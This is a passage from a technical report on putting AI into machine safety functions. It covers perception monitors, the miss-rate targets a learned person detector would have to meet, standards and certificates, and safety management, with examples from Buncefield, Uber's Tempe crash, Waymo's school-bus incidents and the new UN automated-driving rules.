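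Until a builder can show that the robot recovers from all the postures it uses, distance is the more dependable protection. The 1.7-metre robot needs a fence or a scanner that keeps people farther away than the robot can fall, with an allowance for its walking speed and for anything it might drop or throw as it falls. With people at that distance, cutting the power is safe for them again, and the fall damages only the robot.

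## When detecting the danger itself requires AI

A fence or a scanner can keep people away from a falling robot because it doesn't have to recognise them. Suppose the warehouse company wants its trucks to cross an outdoor yard to a second building. The route passes a hedge at a bend and then crosses a road with a traffic signal. The safety scanner cannot distinguish a branch from an arm, so the truck stops whenever the wind blows the hedge into the protective field. It also cannot read the signal, because it measures distance, not colour. A camera with a trained network could do both, but a mistake by the network could then injure someone directly.

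Designers have four options. They should try them in this order, because each relies more on the AI than the one before:

1. Narrow the operating domain until a simple sensor is enough.
2. Require the sensor to detect only that something is there, not what it is.
3. Add a second channel that works differently from the AI.
4. Build the AI into the safety function and show that it is reliable enough.

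### Changing the yard

At 1.5 metres per second the truck needs a protective field 4.66 metres long, which reaches into the hedge on the bend. At 0.5 metres per second it needs only 1.76 metres, which we assume fits within the lane. If the bend is 10 metres long, slowing down adds 13 seconds to each trip. The company could also cut back the hedge or put up a fence.

For the road crossing, the company could install a gate that stays locked unless the signal's control box reports that road traffic has a red light. The gate would also stay locked if the connection failed. With this gate, the truck would not need a camera to read the signal.

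These solutions work because the company controls the yard. A carmaker cannot trim every hedge or connect a cable to every traffic signal, so it has to look for a simpler detection task instead.

### Detecting that something is there

A vehicle can avoid a collision without identifying what is in front of it. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, prove this for a vehicle that must reach a destination without entering any region occupied by an obstacle. Avoiding each region separately is the same as avoiding all of them combined, so the vehicle does not have to tell obstacles apart. It needs only the distance to each obstacle and a line on the road that it must not cross. Underestimating the distance causes needless braking, but overestimating it can cause a crash, so designers need a firm limit on how much the vehicle can overestimate it.

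Perception Simplex applies the Simplex design to detection. A learned system drives the car, while a conventional program uses a laser sensor to look for obstacles that the learned system has missed. If the program finds one the car might hit, the car brakes to a stop.

The program goes up each column of laser beams and calculates the slope between neighbouring points. The slope is zero on a level road and 90 degrees on an upright surface. The program marks an obstacle wherever the slope jumps by more than 10 degrees. If at least two beams hit an upright obstacle, the slope rises from 0 to 90 degrees in at most two steps. One of those steps must be at least 45 degrees, so the program cannot miss the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues write that nobody has yet done this kind of analysis for deep-learning detectors.

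The proof gives a speed limit. One of the paper's example sensors has 64 beams covering 20 degrees and a range of 75 metres. If the beams are evenly spaced, we can calculate how close an obstacle must be before two beams are certain to hit it. The speeds below assume braking at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds.

| Stationary obstacle | Certain detection from | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
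|---|---|---|
| Standing adult, 1.7 m tall | 75 m (the sensor's range) | 28 m/s |
| Sitting child, 0.6 m | 54 m | 24 m/s |
| Person lying down, 0.25 m | 23 m | 15 m/s |
| Box, 0.1 m | 9 m | 9 m/s |

To protect people lying in the road, a company would therefore have to keep the car below about 15 metres per second (53 kilometres per hour). The learned system may often detect them from farther away, but nobody can guarantee that it will.

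The guarantee holds only if the laser light returns from the obstacle, which may not happen with very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. At 75 metres, the obstacle must be at least 17 centimetres wide. At least one beam must also hit the ground in front of the obstacle, so detecting obstacles within 6.7 metres of this sensor requires additional sensors mounted lower down.

Weather matters most. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the sensor's range to a tenth, or 7.5 metres, and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, or 75 centimetres. The sensor sits 2.18 metres above the road, so in dense fog its beams would not reach the ground. The car must recognise such conditions and slow down or stop.

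The guarantee also applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a person who steps into the road. Perception Simplex does protect a person hidden in the hedge, but it still makes the truck brake for the hedge.

### Letting the monitor use the AI's output

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce needless braking by letting the verified monitor use some of the learned system's output. They acknowledge that safety certification standards prohibit this, and work out when it would preserve the original guarantee that the car stops if the obstacle detector is the only part that fails.

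Their answer depends on how information flows through the software:

- The monitor may use the output of a learned function if that function neither feeds the obstacle detector nor receives anything from it. Lane detection is their example.
- It may not use the output of a function that feeds the obstacle detector. A mistake there could make both the detector and the monitor miss the same obstacle, as with the shared dust filter on the truck.
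- They exclude functions that use the obstacle detector's output, because the resulting loop falls outside their proof.

When the monitor has lane information, it brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane. It releases the throttle for obstacles in neighbouring lanes and ignores anything farther away.

The researchers tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, in daylight and clear weather with no other traffic. They made the learned driver miss a stationary obstacle by replaying the commands it had given on an empty road. Each system drove ten times with the obstacle in its lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

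| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The monitor can also send information in the other direction, to the planner. When it rejects a plan, it can report the obstacle's position and request a new plan before braking. It checks the new plan as strictly as the old one. In a second simulator, with a planner that could accept such information, the car completed 29 of 39 routes past an obstacle in its own lane. The learned driver in CARLA could not accept it, so nobody has yet tested communication in both directions together.

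The proof assumes that no sensor fails, and the experiments also assumed correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that lane detection, like brakes, is something any car needs to drive safely. But if the lane detector wrongly places a missed obstacle in the next lane, Synergistic Simplex may not brake for it, whereas Perception Simplex would.

Their formulas show how much this can matter. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane-detection fault leads to a dangerous command, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the monitor. If both detectors fail, the chance of a dangerous command is f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a monitor, f₁ with Perception Simplex, and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex. With assumed values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the chances are 92%, 20% and 56%. The researchers call the added risk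 marginal, which is true only if f₃ is small or the two detectors rarely fail together.

The two functions might often fail together. The definition of an independent function allows two functions to share an input, and in the experiment a single model produced both the lane and obstacle detections from the same camera and laser data, so glare could affect both. A builder would therefore have to measure how often they fail together before relying on the design.

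### How rarely the AI may miss a person

Suppose none of these solutions works in the yard, and the company wants a network to classify the object ahead as a person or a branch. The truck would ignore the scanner whenever the network labels the object a branch. The stopping function needs PL d, so it may have at most one dangerous failure in 1 million hours. If the truck encounters ten people an hour, the network can miss at most one person in 10 million encounters.

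Even that figure is generous, because it includes no allowance for hardware failures. If the brakes and electronics account for 3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the network may miss only one person in about 14 million encounters. The company also cannot argue that most missed people would step aside, because the risk graph already takes that into account.

Under the 3/T rule, it takes 30 million encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most one in 10 million. Fifty trucks that together have 2 million encounters a year would need 15 years.

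Developers usually report a miss rate per image, which can make the target look much easier to reach. Suppose the network misses a person in 1% of images, the camera takes ten images a second, and the truck can still stop if the network detects the person in any of four successive images. If the misses were independent, the network would miss the person in all four images with probability 0.01⁴, or once in 100 million encounters, which is ten times better than the target.

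But successive images show the same person in the same clothes, posture and light. If the network fails to recognise somebody crouching under a grey tarpaulin in one image, it will probably fail in the next. For the following table, we assume that the network never recognises certain people and misses everyone else at random. In every row, it misses an average of 1% of people per image.

| People the network never recognises | Missed encounters |
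|---|---|
| None | one in 100 million |
| One in a million | one in 990,000 |
| One in a thousand | one in 1,000 |
| One in a hundred | one in 100 |

The same 1% can therefore mean that the network is ten times better than required or 100,000 times worse. To judge the network, the company has to test whole encounters and look for the kinds of people and situations that it repeatedly misses.

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety function being developed at a Fraunhofer research institute in Munich. It stops a robot arm for people but not for driverless vehicles, and relies on a neural network to detect people in images from three ceiling cameras. On a deliberately difficult test set with 7,532 labelled people, the network missed 1,897, or about 25%.

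Their target was the much weaker PL b, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They calculated that the network would meet it by combining nine successive images, since 0.25⁹ is less than 10⁻⁵. This calculation compares a probability per group of images with a rate per hour. At ten encounters an hour, meeting PL b would mean missing fewer than one person in a million encounters, which would take 11 images.

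The larger difficulty is that the network made systematic errors. Kurzidem and colleagues state that their calculation holds only if the images are statistically independent, meaning that the network has no such errors. They found that it failed to recognise people hidden behind boxes they were carrying, people in unusual postures such as bending to tie a shoe, and people in unusual clothing such as a fire protection suit.

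Waiting for more images also leaves less distance in which to stop, just as waiting for more scanner sweeps does. Nine images take 0.9 seconds at ten a second, and in that time a truck at full speed and a person walking towards it come 2.8 metres closer.

To catch some of these misses, the Fraunhofer team added extra camera angles and a conventional program that detects motion. The program can detect a moving person whatever they are wearing, so it fails in different situations from the network. But it cannot detect an unconscious person lying still, and it reacts to passing vehicles, which the robot is supposed to ignore. If the designers let the network overrule the program whenever it identifies a vehicle, neither will protect a person whom the network mistakes for one.

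### Assuring the AI itself

The most detailed published guidance on AI in safety functions comes from the car industry. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI that performs a safety-related function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism for something else. It extends the car standards for functional safety (ISO 26262) and for insufficient performance (ISO 21448). *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) recommends first deciding which parts of the system ISO 26262 still covers and which need the new guidance.

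*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this division with an electric motor in which a neural network, instead of a physical sensor, estimates the rotor's position. ISO 26262 applies to the processor and ordinary software that support the network, and ISO/PAS 8800 to the network and its training data. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers trace a dangerous output to a missing property, such as robustness to noise, and then to a weakness in development, such as gaps in the data.

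For a network that detects people in the yard, the company's work under ISO/PAS 8800 might look like this:

- Turn the requirement for the whole truck into requirements for the network, such as the distance at which it must detect a crouching person at dusk.
- Treat the dataset as a safety-related product, with its own requirements, hazard analysis, checks and maintenance.
- Test the network separately, then in the truck, and analyse the causes of its errors.
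- Collect data during operation, and assess the system again after retraining.
- Combine the evidence in an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The document does not specify how much evidence is enough. ISO explains that AI applications vary too widely and change too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee that the risk is low enough. Two companies could follow the guidance and reach different conclusions about similar networks, so the outcome depends a good deal on who reviews the argument.

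ISO/IEC TR 5469, the general technical report on AI and functional safety, instead uses a three-stage realization principle, which divides an AI function into acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from human experts, and processing new inputs to produce outputs. At each stage, developers identify the properties that safety requires, then choose methods for achieving those properties and criteria for deciding whether they have been achieved.

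In the yard, the data stage might require images of people of every height, in rain and at dusk, with labels that a second person has checked. At the learning stage, the developers might have to show that the network recognises people by their bodies and not by their yellow vests. The processing stage covers the truck in use, including how quickly the network responds, what happens when a memory cell fails, and what the truck does when it meets something unfamiliar. A failure at one stage can undo good work at another. A network trained on excellent images may still fail if someone replaces the camera with one that shows colours differently.

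### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input differs from the training data, so it could stop the truck in unfamiliar scenes. Scholz and colleagues include such detectors among the measures for AI systems in operation.

A detector that sounds accurate may still fall far short of the target. Suppose the network never recognises one person in a thousand, and the detector flags 95% of those people as unfamiliar. The truck then misses a person in one of every 20,000 encounters, 500 times the target rate. To meet the target, the detector would have to flag all but one in 10,000 of the people the network never recognises.

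False alarms make this harder. At ten images a second, the detector checks 36,000 images an hour. If it wrongly reports 1% as unfamiliar, it produces 360 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold would avoid most of these stops, but the detector would then miss more unfamiliar people.

Tests can also mislead if they use only obviously strange images. A detector may separate warehouse scenes from photographs of animals and still accept an image of a person under a tarpaulin as normal, because most of the picture looks familiar. The relevant test uses people the network missed and counts how many the detector catches in time for the machine to stop.

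In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey of research, standards and regulation, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) see a role for checking operating data against training data. But they report that it remains unclear exactly how unfamiliar data and changes in the data affect safety. A company can therefore use a detector to stop the truck more often, but it would need its own evidence to claim a lower failure rate.

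### What certified sensors cover

Products with similar descriptions can have very different certificates. The German company LUIS Technology sells a camera for construction machines that uses AI to detect people. According to the company's *LUIS EDGE AI® CAMERA*, the camera is certified under two German test standards, GS-BAU-70 for safety-related assistance systems and GS-BAU-71 for person detection.

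DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) sets out what the current edition of GS-BAU-71 requires. During testing, the machine stands still in light between 50 and 80,000 lux, without heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke. A test person between 1.5 and 1.9 metres tall takes up at least 20 positions in full view and at least 10 partly hidden, with about a third of the body covered. The tester repeats each position with and without high-visibility clothing and a helmet. The camera must detect the person and give a warning every time, with a detection time of no more than 0.3 seconds. It must also not mistake a cylinder for a person, even one covered in high-visibility material.

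This is a useful check on a camera that warns a driver. The tests include kneeling but not lying down, and the height range excludes small children. The camera passes at least 60 trials with a person. Even if those trials were a random sample of real encounters, 60 successes would support only the claim that the miss rate is at most 5%, while the truck's target is one in 10 million. GS-BAU-71 sets no SIL, PL or failure rate.

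Another of the company's cameras has a dedicated safety processor, a check for dirt on the lens, and communication rated ASIL B, according to LUIS Technology's *World innovation*. These features help ensure that the camera is working and its messages arrive correctly, but they do not measure how often the network recognises a person. A buyer should therefore ask which part of the product a safety rating covers.

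Some new sensors are safety-certified to measure distance in three dimensions. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* reports that safeVisionary2, from the German manufacturer SICK, has PL c certification. It monitors a three-dimensional protective field, so it can detect a pipe at head height that a scanner covering only a single plane would miss. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* reports that the sensor maker Sonair offers a safety-certified ultrasonic sensor for similar tasks. Both devices can provide this protection without identifying the object.

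SICK also sells a camera system that uses AI to detect people around large machines. SICK's *VISIONARY A-ASSIST* describes it as a warning and assistance system, although customers can also program it to send automatic stop commands. Sending stop commands does not make it a certified safety function, so on the truck it could assist the planner but could not replace the scanner.

### Whether anyone can certify learned detection

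Engineers disagree about whether a learned detector can carry a moderate safety requirement. Supporters point out that safety standards already accept devices that sometimes fail, and that a PFH is a statistical target. Kurzidem and colleagues argue that developers can improve a system in small steps by finding its weaknesses, collecting more data and adding other sensors until it meets its requirements. But they concede that they have not yet met even PL b, and that no established standard outside the car industry explains how to do so.

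Ullrich and colleagues conclude that the necessary assurance is not yet in place. They don't expect formal proofs for today's complex networks, and they note that adapting a tested network to a new task invalidates the earlier evidence. They still consider assurance based on data the right direction, so their objection to present methods does not rule out future certification.

The main obstacle to using AI to detect danger is finding the network's mistakes and estimating how often people will encounter them. In the Automation World article, David Brandt, chief technology officer of Teradyne Robotics, gives another common reason for caution, that safety is deterministic while AI is probabilistic. This is less of a problem because a network with fixed weights can be as repeatable as any other program.

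The case for certification is therefore strongest where the operating domain limits what the network can encounter. In an indoor robot cell with fixed lighting and a few trained workers in known clothing, developers could test complete encounters across most postures and positions, and might achieve PL b. The yard has changing weather, visitors and a growing hedge, and the truck's stopping function needs PL d. The truck should stop for the hedge until someone can show that the network misses no more than one person in 10 million encounters there.

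## Running the safety management system

Even the truck's simple scanner protects people only while somebody keeps it clean, tests it and notices when the warehouse changes around it. The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot near London in December 2005 showed how protection can fail without such upkeep. One petrol tank had a gauge for the operators and a separate switch to stop the filling if the level got too high. The gauge had stuck 14 times since August, and each time people got it working again without finding out why. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. Nobody at the depot understood this, so the padlock was missing and the switch could not work. When the gauge stuck again, the tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people. British investigators also criticised the switch's supplier for not explaining what the padlock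 was for.

Neglect could undo the truck company's calculation for the loading dock in the same way, and nobody watching the trucks would notice. The company accepts one fall in a thousand years, which requires testing the edge sensor every six months. If the tests slip to every two years, the expected interval between falls shrinks to about 250 years. If a new planner also heads for the edge once a year instead of once every five years, the interval shrinks to less than a hundred years.

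### The Uber crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found a similar decline behind Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a modified Volvo driving itself around a test route at night at 45 miles per hour, with one operator behind the wheel.

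The driving system detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the operator instead. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

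If the car had braked at 6 metres per second squared, starting 0.3 seconds after the system recognised the danger, it would have hit her at 25 to 30 miles per hour, with roughly half the energy.

Uber had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, and had stopped sending a second operator in each car. It had cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road, but it rarely checked the recordings. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode over about eighteen months. Most were minor rear-end collisions, but one car had driven into a bollard in a bicycle lane.

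The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". Uber had no adequate procedure for assessing the combined effect of its changes on risk. After the crash, it enabled the Volvo's braking during automated driving and brought back the second operator, so both safeguards had been practicable.

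The NTSB also told Uber to complete a safety management system (SMS) with four parts: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. The truck company's SMS might look like this (the intervals are assumed).

| Part | Who does what | How often | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The managing director sets the tolerable risks and names who may stop and restart trucks | Yearly, and after any serious accident | Signed policy, list of duties |
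| Risk management | The safety manager keeps the list of hazards and assumptions, and approves changes and bypasses | At every change, with a full review every six months | Hazard log, change forms, permits |
| Assurance | Technicians test the safeguards, an analyst compares results with the assumptions, and an outsider audits the whole system | Tests on schedule, indicators weekly, audit yearly | Test sheets, charts, audit findings |
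| Promotion | Shift leaders train staff and discuss near misses | Before the first shift, yearly, and after relevant changes | Training records, reports and replies |

### Policy and the authority to stop

A safety policy is useful if it settles in advance who has the final say when safety and production conflict. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, draft guidance on the United Nations' new rules for automated driving lists five things a manufacturer's policy must cover: principles and objectives, risks over the product's whole life, the organisation's structure, evidence of commitment, and ways to involve staff.

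In the warehouse, anyone should be able to stop a truck without asking permission. Restarting it after it has touched a person, or after a safeguard has failed, should require the safety manager's signature. The safety manager should report to the managing director rather than the head of logistics, who has to answer for late pallets and so has a reason to want trucks restarted quickly.

Some events should stop the whole fleet automatically. The policy could list any injury, the same safety function failing on two trucks within a week, and any doubt about which version of the planner is running. These thresholds should be agreed in advance, because people arguing about them while fifty trucks stand idle will see the cost of waiting more clearly than the risk of restarting.

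### Hazards, suppliers and proof tests

The safety manager's main tool is the hazard log, which lists each hazard with its safety function and the assumptions behind it. Every assumption needs a limit and a person responsible for it. For example, the log might include the assumption that the trucks slow by at least 1 metre per second squared on wet concrete, with a note that the safety controller records every stop and the maintenance lead checks the figures each Monday.

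Some of these assumptions depend on suppliers. A manufacturer may change the scanner's internal software, or a camera supplier may substitute a new image chip. The purchase contract should require suppliers to give notice of such changes, promptly report defects found at other customers' sites, and provide instructions that explain why each step of a test matters. Carmakers face the same problem. In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, British officials consider approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. This could avoid repeated assessments, but they warn that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

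A proof test finds hidden failures only if technicians do it in the right order. They should test the edge sensor as they find it, before cleaning or adjusting it. If they wipe the lens first, they will record a pass for a sensor that dirt had blocked for weeks. A second person should then check that the sensor is back in service. Such a check would have caught the missing padlock at Buncefield. The safety controller can also block automatic driving when a test is overdue.

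The results also test the calculation. The company assumed that each edge sensor develops a hidden failure once in 50 years, so its fifty sensors should have about one a year between them. If that assumption is right, the chance of four or more in one year is only about 2%. If the company finds that many, it should shorten the test interval while it looks for a cause.

### Permits for bypassing a safeguard

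Technicians sometimes have a good reason to switch off a safeguard, such as tracing a fault that appears only when the truck moves. But leaving the edge sensor disconnected for even one week a year adds 0.019 to its probability of failure on demand, which alone is nearly four times the permitted 0.005.

A permit should therefore state:

- which safeguard on which truck is out of service, and why
- what protects people in the meantime, such as a closed aisle or a crawling speed enforced by the safety controller
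- who issued the permit, who received it, and when it expires, at the latest at the end of the shift
- who tested the safeguard afterwards and returned the truck to service.

Nobody should issue a permit to themselves. A tag on the truck should show that a bypass is in force, because the next shift may not look in the office. Before the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which killed 167 people, one crew had removed a pump's relief valve for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. The public inquiry concluded that gas escaped where the valve had been and exploded.

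The safety manager should also count the permits. Ten permits a month for the same cleaning job mean that the truck needs a better maintenance mode.

### Changing the AI model

The amount of new code or training is a poor guide to what a change affects. A new planner can leave most of the safety argument intact, and retraining may affect only the demand rates. But changing one number in a settings file can raise the speed limit from 1.5 to 2 metres per second, which lengthens the protective field needed for someone walking towards the truck from 4.66 to 6.48 metres.

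| Change | Effect on the safety argument | Work before release |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the planner on new images from the same warehouse | Intact if demand rates stay within their limits | Replay, separation tests, staged release |
| A higher speed limit or a heavier load | Reopens the stopping distances | New calculation, brake tests, new protective field |
| A new area, such as the yard | Reopens the operating domain and hazard list | Hazard analysis and every affected safety function |
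| A new computer or camera for the planner | Reopens the separation | Tests of power, timing and shared causes |
| Permission for the planner to edit the safety controller's map | Removes the separation | Refuse it, or make a new argument |
| Retraining a network inside a safety function | Ends the validity of its test record | Complete tests of the new version |

For a routine retraining, the company could follow six steps:

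1. The developers give one version number to the weights, settings and map together, and write down what changed.
2. The safety manager goes through the assumptions in the hazard log and marks each as unaffected, in need of a check, or broken. A broken assumption ends the routine procedure.
3. Engineers run the new planner on recorded sensor data and count how often its commands would have exceeded a speed limit or approached the dock edge. This only screens out bad versions, because recordings cannot show how people would have reacted to a different path.
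4. A technician repeats the separation tests on one truck in a closed aisle.
5. Five trucks run the new version for a total of 2,000 hours, about five weeks, while the others keep the old one.
6. If the results stay within their limits, half the fleet changes over, and then the rest.

Someone who did not develop the planner should approve each stage. If a new version has a flaw that causes one serious event in 10,000 hours, five trucks running it for five weeks would have 0.2 such events on average, compared with two if all fifty trucks switched at once. A company that retrains every month cannot give each version five weeks with five trucks. It has to either use more trucks in the trial, which exposes more people at once, or retrain less often.

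The old version must stay ready for use, and the company should practise going back to it. Going back can also be unsafe. For example, if somebody has moved the racks since the change, the old planner may rely on an outdated map.

### Watching the assumptions

The staged release needs a limit for its results. The safety controller cuts the drive power when a truck exceeds the local speed limit, and we assume that the present planner causes this twice per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the company should expect four activations in a 2,000-hour trial, but it counts nine.

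If activations occur independently at a constant rate, their number N follows the Poisson distribution, and the chance of nine or more is

P(N ≥ 9) = 1 − Σ e⁻⁴ 4ᵏ/k!, summed from k = 0 to 8,

which is about 2%. The company should pause the release and examine each activation. If all nine happened at one corner on the same afternoon, they may have a single cause, such as a spill, and the calculation does not apply. Comparing the new version with the trucks that kept the old one over the same weeks also helps, since a busy season would affect both.

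If the company checks twelve harmless updates in a year, a limit of nine gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The limit also misses real changes, as the following table shows.

| True activations per 1,000 hours | Chance of an alarm: 2,000 hours, limit 9 | Chance of an alarm: 8,000 hours, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (unchanged) | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 41% | 91% |
| 6 | 85% | over 99% |

The five-week trial would probably miss a planner that exceeds the speed limit twice as often as before. The company therefore has to keep counting these events after the whole fleet has changed over, when the fleet accumulates 8,000 hours in only about two weeks.

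Too few activations are also suspicious. If the rate is unchanged, a 2,000-hour trial has only a 1.8% chance of having no activations. If there are none, the planner may have improved, but the speed monitor may also have failed or somebody may have bypassed it.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft UN guidance distinguishes safety performance indicators, which track the machine, from key performance indicators, which track the management system. Safety performance indicators include activations, stopping distances and near misses. Key performance indicators include overdue tests, expired permits and the time taken to correct a fault. The company needs both, because the trucks may perform well for months after people have stopped testing the sensors.

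Near misses are useful because injuries are too rare to show a trend. The European Commission tested two possible indicators on recorded road traffic that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. An indicator like this can help find a dangerous trend in a fleet, but the result does not show that it can predict a particular crash.

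When an indicator crosses its limit, someone has to find the cause, correct it by a deadline and check that the correction worked. Learned software makes the cause harder to find. Japan has raised this problem for cars in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, because investigators can see little of how the model reached a decision and may be unable to reproduce the decision. If the company retrains the planner to correct the problem, the new version has to go through the same six steps.

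### Competence and reporting

Promotion covers the training and communication that the other three parts depend on. The company should list who may reset a jammed truck, carry out a proof test, issue a permit or release a planner, and test whether each person can do the tasks they are listed for. A certificate from the truck's supplier does not show that a technician can find a scanner that has slipped out of position.

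Watching a machine that rarely fails is especially difficult. A supervisor who watches one truck for 40 hours a week and has to step in once per 1,000 hours will do so about twice a year. The NTSB called the Uber operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The truck company can run drills with simulated faults, but it should not treat a supervisor's attention as a replacement for the scanner.

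Staff also have to report near misses, including their own mistakes. They will soon stop if they are blamed or get no answer, so the safety manager should reply to each report, say within a week. The manager should look into a sudden drop in reports as carefully as a rise.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In 2025, some Waymo driverless taxis slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on. The correction that followed shows why a company has to check whether a fix works in service.

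The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 into Waymo cars passing school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo had said updates would resolve the problem. In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

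On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin came upon a school bus picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

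The car correctly stopped, then moved again because an assistant gave it a wrong answer, so retraining the perception software would not fix the problem. Waymo could change the assistants' training and what their screens show, or it could limit their authority so that they can keep a car waiting but cannot release it while its sensors detect a stop arm.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

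That is encouraging, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and the police do not cite every violation. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that record passing vehicles. Such recordings make it possible to count violations without relying on Waymo's software to detect its own mistakes. A warehouse can get similar evidence from a fixed camera above a busy crossing.

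### The new international rules

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted two texts on self-driving vehicles, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both make a safety management system (SMS) central to approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting explained that the texts rely more on the SMS, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks.

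A manufacturer has five main duties:

- Run an SMS from development through to use on the road, and submit it to audit, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes.
- Show that its simulations and other test environments are credible.
- Write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. An authority or appointed assessor reviews it.
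- Monitor the vehicles in service and report significant safety events.
- Fit a recorder for safety-relevant data, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists among the requirements.

The two texts share their technical content but differ in legal force. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, explains that UN Regulations bind the countries that apply them, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. A GTR is a template for national rules, and countries such as the United States, China and Canada decide what to do with it. The American regulator NHTSA adds in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that a country that cannot adopt a GTR has to explain why in writing.

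Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months, the regulation would be adopted and take effect on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after the June vote, which is too early for this regulation.

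The European Union already has its own law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and report in-service data, because performance tests alone cannot cover such complex systems. It also gives each approved version of the software an identification number, so authorities can tell which software an approval covers. The comparison below uses the original 2022 EU text, which the Commission has since amended.

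| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 | EU 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Binding where countries apply it | Template for national rules | Binding in the EU |
| Scope | Automated cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, including those that hand back to a driver | Automated passenger and goods vehicles | Fully automated vehicles in a set area, on a set route or in automated parking |
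| Benchmark | A competent and careful human driver | The same | The overall risk of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service |

The EU benchmark, read literally, is easier to meet because the overall risk of human driving includes the risk from drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed several additions to the UN rules, including an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Unlike a worn brake, a mistake in an update can affect thousands of cars on the same day. The Commission also wants a clearer division of duties between manufacturers and operators, and a set procedure for correcting each problem found and, if necessary, reviewing the approval. These were still proposals when the GlobalAutoRegs summary appeared.

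The truck company can write a recovery plan without waiting for a rule. It should cover who can stop all fifty trucks, how staff will clear any that block emergency exits, and how many trucks restart at a time. The company should also rehearse stopping every truck at once, because doing so can create a hazard.

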